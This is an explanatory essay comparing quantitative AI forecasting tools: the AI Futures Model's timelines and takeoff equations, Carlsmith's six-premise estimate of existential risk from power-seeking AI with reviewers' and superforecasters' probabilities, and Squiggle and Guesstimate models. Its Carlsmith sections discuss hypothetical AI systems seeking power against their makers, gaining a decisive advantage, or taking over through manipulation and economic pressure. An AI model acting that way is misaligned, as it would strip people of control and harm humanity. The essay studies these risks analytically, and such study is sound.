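`research effort = research taste T × experiment throughput X`

The median human researcher has a taste of 1. In the December settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, had a taste of 3.7, meaning that each experiment they select is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher selects. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in E, and AI replaces the humans it surpasses, starting with the weakest. The company's taste is the average of whoever is left, so it improves slowly at first and faster once AI passes the better researchers. Extending the scale to an AI nine standard deviations above the median gives a taste of about 45. A survey of twelve people roughly supports the scale within the human range, but nobody knows whether it holds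 that far beyond it.

The last equation turns effort into progress:

`growth rate of S = research effort / S^β`

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A larger S raises E, which raises the share of coding that AI can do and its research taste. The calculation then repeats with the new values.

### When better taste outruns harder ideas

Once AI does all the research, extra coding labour adds little, because compute for experiments is the bottleneck. What happens next depends on β and on m, the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles.

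Hold compute and coding fixed, and take the median values from Lifland's December settings, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. When software efficiency doubles, the next doubling needs 2^0.315, or 1.24, times as much research effort to arrive equally fast. Better taste supplies only 2^0.248, or 1.19, times as much. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5% longer than the one before. Taste itself doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, and by then the delay has grown to about 20%. In general:

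`time for the next doubling of taste / time for this one = 2^(β/m − 1)`

If the first doubling of taste takes a year, the formula gives these results.

| m, with β at 0.315 | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for all later doublings to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.248 | 12, 14.5, 17.5, 21 | never |
| 0.315 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 0.63 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months after the start |

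In the last row, infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years. The makers call this a taste-only singularity, which occurs whenever m is greater than β. The full model also caps intelligence, so the curve eventually flattens, although usually after ASI.

With Lifland's settings, m is above β in 38% of the Monte Carlo runs. It is not above β in the median run, which takes five years to go from an Automated Coder to ASI. Many runs without a singularity still reach ASI quickly, because the company's compute keeps growing and better coding continues to help a little.

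### Which sliders matter

The playground first shows five sliders, for the parameters its makers found most influential. Three of them set the time-horizon trend: the present doubling time, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the 33 parameters are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that simplify the model by switching off some features. A remote server solves the equations, so the result takes about a second to appear.

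In the makers' sensitivity analysis, the same three parameters have the most effect on the date of the Automated Coder. The second has by far the largest effect, and according to METR, it alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too loosely defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

The time between the Automated Coder and ASI depends most on the slope of automated research taste, which is how many standard deviations AI gains as effective compute grows. But at least six other parameters can also stretch a typical takeoff beyond six and a half years, including the rate of software progress in 2024, the value of a top researcher's taste, and how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its compute. The tool is therefore better at isolating disagreements about when the Automated Coder arrives, where two people have three numbers to compare,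 than disagreements about takeoff, where they have at least seven.

In the model, a reader who enters a slow trend in coding also gets a slow takeoff, whether or not they believe in one. Soon after the launch, making each horizon doubling only 1% quicker than the last gave an Automated Coder in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039 and February 2044, so both takeoffs lasted four years and two months. When each doubling was 10% quicker than the last, takeoff started earlier and lasted only 2.7 years. The makers attribute this to their projection that compute will grow more slowly in later years, so a late takeoff adds less new compute. Kokotajlo himself doubts this link and suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast because so many chips would have piled up by then.

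Kwa built an eight-parameter model to test how much the AI Futures Model's extra detail affects its results. He left out the time horizon and research taste, and assumed that AI's share of research tasks approaches 100% without reaching it. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and most of his runs reach between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Only runs with both slow automation and ideas that quickly become harder to find gave dates later than 2036. He concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This gives some reassurance about its 25 extra parameters, but less about the assumptions that both models share, including continued growth in compute and a smooth S-curve of automation. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model and gives little weight to its exact dates.

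### Two makers, two sets of numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo each supply their own values. The table shows where they differ most clearly.

| | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon, December 2025 | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder, December 2025 | 125 years | 3 years |
| Model's median date for an Automated Coder, December 2025 | late 2030 | late 2029 |
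| His own median after adjustments, December 2025 | mid-2032 | late 2029 |
| Slope of automated research taste, August 2026 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Value of a top researcher's taste, August 2026 | 4 | 4 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's model dates differ by only about a year, despite a fortyfold gap in the required horizon, because both expect doublings to shorten. Kokotajlo thinks that 125 years is far more than AI would need before coding stopped being the bottleneck. Their disagreement about taste probably matters more. The slope and the value of top taste together determine m. Scaling Lifland's December figure in proportion gives an m of about 0.29 for his August settings and about 0.375 for Kokotajlo's. If both keep β at 0.315, each doubling of taste takes about 7% longer than the last on Lifland's numbers and about 10% less time on Kokotajlo's. This rough calculation ignores any other differences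 between them, but it suggests that they disagree about whether the typical intelligence explosion speeds up or fades.

According to the Longterm Wiki, the site switched its default parameters from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's in January 2026 to reduce public confusion. Based on the December figures, the switch makes the displayed date about a year earlier, though the model itself did not change. Neither default represents the project's consensus.

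### Why the makers adjust the answer

Lifland moved the model's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the date by which one is 90% likely from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were that the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and that its makers assumed progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, when data might run short. He had also moved the forecast of the project's earlier model, the one behind *AI 2027*, from December 2028 to 2030, and he says he is glad he did. His grounds for that are weaker than they sound, because the event had not happened and he was judging the old forecast mainly by the new model.

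Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the opposite direction, making it faster. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to ASI within three years, and he raised it to 60%. The model's median for that interval is five years, and his is about two. He did so because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design, builds chip factories or speeds up the whole economy, and because companies could turn to research that needs less compute.

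Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. He said the model conflicted with his own sense that the milestone was less than five years away. He thought his intuitions were probably wrong, so he moved his forecast later. He trusted the model less on takeoff, and shifted some probability towards faster outcomes.

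Although its makers do not adopt its output unchanged, the playground is a fair guide to Lifland's view on dates, because his adjustment is small compared with the two decades that a single slider can add. It is less useful for takeoff speed, where his median is less than half the model's, for reasons that a user cannot enter because the model has no parameter for robots in chip factories. Davidson's older model does include feedback through hardware research and the economy, so a reader who shares Lifland's reasoning can test it there.

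The adjustments also show that people can bypass an explicit model. Someone who dislikes a result can accept every parameter and then appeal to unknown errors, which is legitimate but nearly impossible to check. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, the third of the forecasters, found a better way by writing his doubts about takeoff as rules for altering the simulated results. Each run gets a maximum takeoff length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit, and a quarter of the runs get a minimum of six months. Critics can dispute these numbers more easily than they can dispute a hunch.

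### The 2026 updates

In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (In his December post, Lifland had given mid-2032 rather than early 2032.) The medians moved partly because the project switched to a revised version of METR's test suite and added results for three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

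The other causes were changed parameters. Both men shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, largely because the revised suite showed a faster trend and the new models stayed on it, but also because of further analysis of older results. Kokotajlo then made a judgment call, cutting his required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each it can explain at most about six months of his shift, and less if later doublings are quicker. Most of the movement in both forecasts therefore came from measurements.

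In its August update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people strongly disagreed about the shape of the trend. The update added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the project now weights most heavily, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Users can switch between the methods with a menu on the site.

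A simple version of the uplift method has three parameters and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table starts from August 2026 and shows what happens when a reader changes one value at a time.

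| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| none | May 2028 |
| requirement of 32, as in the full model's median | September 2028 |
| doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| uplift of 4 today | September 2027 |
| uplift of 1.04 today | April 2030 |

The last two rows cover the range of the evidence. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4 in April 2026, though an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Choosing between these figures moves the date by only about two and a half years. Better measurement could narrow the choice now, while the dispute over the shape of the time-horizon trend may stay open for years.

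Kwa argued in February that measures such as uplift would pin the forecast down better than time horizons, and the makers moved to uplift six months later. Kokotajlo had already seen the same weakness, writing in December that he would prefer an uplift trend if the data existed, so the move does not seem to have been just a concession to a critic.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he called this a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because he chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same compute projections and the same equations for AI research. The model's makers tried not to look at results while choosing values, but they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. For example, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and the makers expected this to slow and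 used five- to sevenfold.

The dates were slightly earlier than in April, but the two sets are not strictly comparable. Starting in August, the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, whereas the earlier ones left this unclear. Kokotajlo subtracted one month from the model's date because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

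The model now simulates the time a company needs to retrain its AI before a better algorithm takes effect, which slowed takeoff somewhat. Lifland also raised his slope of research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 and his value of top taste from 3.7 to 4, which speeds takeoff up. He did so after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests how well AI systems choose experiments. The change closed about a fifth of the gap between his slope and Kokotajlo's. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for TED-AI are still about as far apart as before, and when a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

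## What happens when experts put their own numbers into one argument for catastrophe?

Unlike the models of takeoff and growth, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability of a catastrophe, specifically an existential one caused by 2070 by AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions. He chose that year partly because many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right.

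The argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they can predict reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people.

### Six premises

1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
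2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
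6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the answer is their product:

`0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051`

The product after four premises is 13.5%, which is Carlsmith's chance of trillion-dollar damage.

Changing one premise's probability changes the total in proportion. Lowering the third from 40% to 15% gives a total of 1.9%, and raising it to 75% gives 9.6%. One doubtful premise can bring the total arbitrarily close to zero, but making either of the 40% premises certain raises it only to 12.8%. A reader who starts from Carlsmith's numbers has to raise at least four of the six to get above 50%.

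Carlsmith describes his figures as unstable. The total ranges from about 1% with his low estimates for the premises to 40% with his high ones, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell what changed. Raising each of the first five premises by 15% of its value would be enough to bring the total above 10%.

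### What the reviewers entered

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked reviewers to assess the report and give their own probabilities. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, it chose some reviewers because they were likely to disagree in one direction or the other. Others were thoughtful people from different fields, or had answered a note sent to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Open Philanthropy did not prioritize mainstream machine learning researchers. The reviews are therefore useful as a collection of objections, but the reviewers' average probability is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

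The table gives the twelve published sets of figures in per cent, with Carlsmith's own and the medians from a later exercise with superforecasters (generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts).

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1tn damage | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77 |
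| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
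| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The reviewers agreed most on the last premise. Eight of the nine who gave a usable figure put it at 70% or more. Anonymous 2's tiny figure may reflect a misreading of the premise. The reviewers also agreed somewhat on incentives, where four of the eleven who answered entered 80%. But they had all read Carlsmith's figures first, including his 80% for that premise. Aschenbrenner's answers to premises 2, 3 and 4 are identical to Carlsmith's, so some of the apparent agreement is probably anchoring.

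They differed most on premise 3, almost entirely because of Thorstad, a philosopher who gave it one chance in a thousand. That figure and his 0.5% for premise 5 put his total at about one in five million. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been 0.7%. His doubts centre on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power because they would find it useful. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results cited in support of that claim.

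Leaving out Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the widest gaps are on premises 1 and 4. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the first three premises hold. Anonymous 1 gave 90% and 10%. Both arrived at 2% overall, so anyone who saw only their totals would think they agreed. Wallace suspects that nobody will work out how to build such systems without also coming to understand their goals. Anonymous 1 expects early, smaller failures to alert people in time.

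Several people declined to complete the chain of premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replaced it with a shorter one. Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, and Anonymous 2 gave none for premise 3. An academic economist who works on AI wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters to assess the same premises. They worked alone first, then as a team, questioning each other's views on a shared platform, and made a final round of updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

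The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Multiplied together, their medians imply a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. But if that damage happens, Carlsmith's figures give a 38% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, while theirs give 2%. Nearly all of the gap is therefore about whether people could recover from a very large AI disaster, and whether permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the second question mostly ethical, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

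Two of their other answers are harder to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance of feasible APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The two terms are defined differently, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap. One forecaster gave two sets of probabilities because the answer depended on what "strategic awareness" meant.

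### The Analytica version

In 2023 the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) turned the six premises into a model that runs in a web browser. Its makers hoped it would help people in opposing camps discuss specific assumptions. They pointed to a dispute over old oil platforms off the Santa Barbara coast, where they say a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. The comparison is encouraging but generous, because engineers have removed platforms before and can estimate the cost, while no one has observed any of the events in Carlsmith's chain.

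As the user moves the six sliders, the model shows the probability of reaching each stage, ending with existential catastrophe. Users should also choose a time frame, but the calculation doesn't include it.

A menu lets users replace their own figures with Carlsmith's, any reviewer's, or the median of all reviewers, which gives 9.15%. The model shows no result for reviewers who didn't accept the six steps.

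A second menu adds what the makers call meta-uncertainty, a range around each probability that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed:

1. The model converts each reviewer's probability p into log-odds, `ln(p / (1 − p))`. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, 10% becomes −2.2 and 0.1% becomes −6.9.
2. For each premise, it fits a bell curve centred on the median answer and as wide as the reviewers' spread.
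3. In a Monte Carlo simulation, it draws from the six curves, converts the values back to probabilities and multiplies them.

Half of the simulated products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

The remaining inputs concern the outside view, which means judging a forecast by how similar forecasts have fared. The makers discuss five considerations, including the poor record of past predictions of doom and the argument that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. The user turns these into two credences between 0 and 1, then chooses how much weight to give the outside view, their own six figures and each reviewer's figures. If the chain gives 5% and the outside view gives 1%, a plain weighted average would be 4% with three times as much weight on the chain, and 3% with equal weights.

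The outside-view inputs address an objection that the sliders alone can't capture. Some sceptics find no particular fault in the argument but distrust long, abstract arguments in general, and the makers thought this might explain part of the gap between superforecasters and AI safety researchers. The inputs let users express that distrust as a visible number. They also let users reproduce almost any prior belief, since someone who dislikes the argument's result can outweigh it without changing any premise.

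### Why is one median 9% and the other 1%?

The two figures combine the same opinions in different ways. The 9.15% appears to come from taking the median answer to each premise and multiplying them, but no reviewer gave the median answer to every premise. Of the nine reviewers who completed all six premises, four entered 30% or less for at least one, and all four had totals of 2.3% or lower.

Adding a spread of opinion lowers the median further. Suppose an argument has only two premises, and opinion on each is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. Multiplying the medians gives 25%. The nine equally likely pairs have products of 1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 25%, 45%, 45% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%.

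The effect is much larger with six premises, and fitting the curves in log-odds strengthens it. Thorstad's 0.1% is so far from the other answers to premise 3 that it widens the fitted curve on both sides. The curve now includes tiny probabilities that can reduce the product almost to zero, while the higher probabilities it adds can raise the product very little because no probability exceeds 100%.

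The makers show the same effect with Carlsmith's own figures. As they widen the range around each figure, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves. They argue that the mean is the relevant number, since someone who is unsure whether a risk is 1% or 9% should act as if it were 5%. So a chart of medians can make the risk look lower when only the uncertainty about the premises has grown.

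The model also draws each premise independently, though its makers acknowledge that a person's estimates for different premises are probably related. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, gave high figures for almost every premise. The next table shows how much this matters, using only the nine reviewers who gave a figure for every premise.

| How to combine the nine reviewers | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's six figures, then take the median | 3.5% |
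| Take the median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's six figures, then take the mean | 11% |
| Take the mean for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |

The last two rows would match if people's answers to different premises were unrelated. Mixing Kokotajlo's answer to one premise with Garfinkel's answer to another produces a combination that neither of them believes, and mixing answers this way halves the average risk. None of the four figures is the definitive expert estimate, and a user who sees only "median of all reviewers" can't tell how much the result depends on the method used to combine the answers.

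### Does a chain of "and" steps push the answer down?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a three-premise version of the argument from the appendix to Carlsmith's report: APS systems become feasible, making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and thought even this was probably too low.

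His complaint about the method is what Yudkowsky called the multiple stage fallacy. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, sets out its three parts while criticising a different argument, which had five stages and ended at 2.6%. First, when people estimate a later stage, they often don't update enough on the earlier ones having happened. Anyone answering premise 5 has to imagine a world where alignment proved hard, developers deployed dangerous systems anyway and a trillion dollars of damage followed, and a government that let this happen is probably not very competent. Second, people leave out other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total. Someone who never enters more than 90% for any premise cannot get above 53% with six premises, however strong the evidence.

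Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, and says he would add a percentage point or two to his total for such cases. But he defended breaking claims into parts in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, replying that a claim stated whole can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. He checked his total with a three-premise version, which gave him almost the same result. That is weak reassurance because, as he says, he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

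The reviewers provide a better test, since some of them also gave an overall figure that was separate from the product:

- Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.
- Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he would have predicted a couple of per cent, and thought the number of steps might have biased him downwards.
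- The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians.

All three differences are in the direction that Soares's objection predicts. The chain seems to lower people's estimates by between a third and four-fifths. That is substantial, but far too small to explain the almost 200-fold gap between Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates. It also isn't clear that the direct estimates are more accurate, since people who judge a complicated story as a whole tend to forget how many steps it needs.

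A chain can also push an estimate up. If people must survive each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster gives them a 99% chance each year, the chance of disaster comes to 63%. Harms uses this example to show how misleading a generic number for each stage can be. Soares thinks survival does have this form, because many things have to go right. Others think humanity usually muddles through without meeting any fixed list of conditions. The Analytica modelers thought users should be uncertain about which form is correct, but their model contains only Carlsmith's.

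Experts can also estimate the risk without a chain of premises. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* contrasts Carlsmith's method with that of Peter Wildeford, who listed 13 possible outcomes for the century and gave each a probability. Five of them count as AI catastrophes and add up to about 25%. They include outcomes that Carlsmith's premises exclude, such as a group of people using AI to take over the world (4%) and the abuse of animals or digital minds (7%). A list like this has the opposite weakness to a chain, because each added disaster raises the total, even if its probability is small.

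### What the workshop wanted to change

When fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, discussed the Analytica model at a workshop, many of their suggestions concerned the premises themselves.

Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into separate questions about how likely it is that someone builds a misaligned APS system and how hard it is to build an aligned one. As written, the premise can be true when careful developers have safe systems and reckless ones don't. The probabilities of premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on whether safe systems exist to defend against the misaligned ones, so anyone estimating them has to average over very different worlds, with no way to show this in the answer.

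They also found that the trillion-dollar threshold fit some kinds of takeover poorly, since an AI could gain power legally, or through manipulation and economic pressure, without a visible disaster. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count as damage. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) bases its own claims on Carlsmith's but leaves out the dollar figure. Its corresponding claim is only that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

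The participants found "advanced capability" too vague and suggested replacing it with more measurable skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which AI acquires these skills could matter. An AI that understands its situation before it can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that serve as a warning. One with dangerous skills but little understanding might still do something catastrophic, such as releasing a biological weapon.

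Participants wanted to give the outside view as much weight as the chain, which was more than it had by default. They also thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that switching to one biased towards pessimism would not solve the problem.

### Same number, different meaning

Shared premises are only useful for comparison if people interpret them the same way. Garfinkel and Carlsmith both entered 80% for incentives, but an exchange below the reviews revealed that they had different ideas of planning, one of the three properties that define an APS system. Garfinkel thought an important sign of planning was that a system makes better decisions when it has more time to think, without further training. Carlsmith required only that a system choose its actions by simulating their results. This difference could affect which systems count as dangerous, but the table doesn't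 show it.

Much later, a critic said Carlsmith's 80% now looked absurdly low, reading it as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other readers pointed out that the premise is narrower. Carlsmith's remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that systems that don't combine planning with strategic awareness will do the work well enough.

The chain also separates beliefs that have a common cause. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, mainly by thinking better than people do. That belief raises his estimates for both trillion-dollar damage and permanent loss of power. It also makes the distinction between them seem pointless to him, because he sees only a narrow range of abilities at which an AI could do enormous damage and still be stopped. Carlsmith expects more gradual development, with time for people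 to respond. In his comments on Soares's review, he asked how Soares's estimates would change if takeoff were slower or a decisive advantage harder to get, and suggested that this was an important source of their disagreement. The Analytica model has no slider for takeoff speed or for the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage.

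## What do Squiggle and Guesstimate models let a critic change?

A Guesstimate model is written out in full as cells, and a Squiggle model as lines of code. A critic can copy either one and change a number, delete a step, or add one that the original author left out, such as takeoff speed. These changes aren't limited to a fixed set of sliders.

### Guesstimate

Boing Boing (2015) reported the launch of Ozzie Gooen's Guesstimate that December. In his launch post, *Guesstimate*, Gooen explains that the range in a spreadsheet cell runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so someone who enters 2 to 30 is 90% sure the true value lies between those numbers. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with about 5,000 draws.

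Suppose someone wants to know how much one more AI safety researcher reduces the chance of a catastrophe. With invented figures, the model needs three input cells:

- the risk if the field stays as it is: 2% to 30%
- the share of that risk that doubling the field would remove: 1% to 20%
- the number of researchers in the field today: 1,000 to 5,000

The fourth cell holds the formula:

`reduction per researcher = risk × share removed / field size`

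If each range is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median reduction is 1.5 in a million, and 90% of the results lie between 0.18 and 14 in a million.

FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) warns against estimating a range by multiplying all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. Here that gives 0.04 to 60 in a million, a 1,500-fold range instead of one of about 80-fold. This method exaggerates the range because three unrelated inputs rarely all come out badly. The chance that all three fall in their worst 5% is 1 in 8,000.

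### Squiggle

Gooen later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), whose team wrote Squiggle and called it "Guesstimate as a programming language" in *Announcing Squiggle Early Access*. The same model takes four lines:

```
risk = 0.02 to 0.3
shareRemoved = 0.01 to 0.2
fieldSize = 1000 to 5000
perResearcher = risk * shareRemoved / fieldSize
```

A critic can replace any of the numbers, as with a slider. Now take a critic who believes that some safety research also helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. That person can add one line and rewrite another:

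```
shareAdded = 0.005 to 0.1
perResearcher = risk * (shareRemoved - shareAdded) / fieldSize
```

The mean result falls from 3.7 in a million to 1.9 in a million, and in about 30% of the runs the extra researcher makes a catastrophe more likely. The original model could not produce a negative result, whatever ranges a critic entered, because it only multiplies and divides positive numbers.

Users can store and share these programs on Squiggle Hub, a free website that shows the results beside the code, by default from 1,000 random draws. According to *Announcing Squiggle Hub*, every model on the site was public at launch, and readers could copy code from any of them. In the announcement's example, an imaginary user named Ovidia estimates the value of work on AI alignment, AI policy and biosafety. Another imaginary user, Eskil, likes her estimates and builds them into his own model of where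 to donate.

Eskil agrees with Ovidia, so the example shows little about critics. *What is estimational programming?* suggests a "diff" of two people's files, which lists the lines that differ and is closer to what critics need. For the edit above, a diff would show one new line and one altered line. But a diff only works well if the second person started from the first person's file. If the critic had started from a blank page, nearly every line would differ, even where the two agree.

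### Having a language model write the model

This freedom requires writing code. QURI found that even highly skilled experts often struggled with the basic programming and made errors in their models, so it built Squiggle AI, which turns a plain-English question into a Squiggle program. According to *Introducing Squiggle AI*, a language model writes a first attempt, repairs it until it runs, and then, if the user wants, checks the estimates for suspicious results and adds documentation. The launch version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took up to three minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents a run. Gooen said it had cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. By launch, only 30 people outside the team had used it, for a total of 168 runs.

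Squiggle AI's makers tell users not to trust its default numbers. Its outputs are often highly overconfident and leave out important considerations, and separate runs on the same question often reach very different results. It is therefore more useful to a critic for a model structure to argue with than for the values.

QURI has stopped developing these tools. In 2026 Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time staff. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub will stay online, with funding committed for at least four years of basic upkeep. Asked why he had not turned the tools into a business, Gooen gave several reasons, including that language models had become much more powerful and were changing the trade-offs around decision tools.

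A user of Squiggle AI had raised a similar point at its launch, after finding that Claude could make charts with sliders directly, with less frustration. If that becomes the usual way to build a model, critics will have less reason to edit someone else's. Two people who each ask a chatbot for a model will get different structures, and will have to work out how these correspond before they can compare their numbers.

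### AI models built with these tools

Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that people mostly use it to estimate costs and make forecasts in small companies, and that the most popular model shows how long it takes to get ready for preschool. But in the comments on Gooen's launch post, one reader shared a model of the question used above, the expected reduction in extinction risk from one more AI safety researcher. It built on what the reader called "the GPP model", probably after the Global Priorities Project. The reader invited others to "play with the numbers and note your estimate!" Nobody in the thread posted an estimate. The other commenters asked for more kinds of distribution or questioned whether the ranges in an unrelated example were too narrow.

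When asked how likely an "AGI Manhattan Project" was in the next decade, Squiggle AI wrote a model that gave 24%, mostly through scenarios in which a crisis prompts the project. Its makers say they typically chose their examples from two or three attempts. Separate runs can disagree widely, so the 24% is only one possible result, and the range was not published. The breakdown into scenarios is more useful, because a reader who doubts that a crisis would prompt the project can find that line and change it.

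The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, also experimented with Squiggle in 2022 to estimate the value of different grants.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A simplified version of his model fits in a few lines of Squiggle.

Suppose that AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten but might kill everyone first. The model needs a common unit for both, so let a 1% rise in consumption from today's level add about 0.01 to the value of a year of life. In this unit a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6. That corresponds to someone who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at $240,000. The gamble breaks even when

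`(1 − risk) × value of a year with AI = value of a year without AI`

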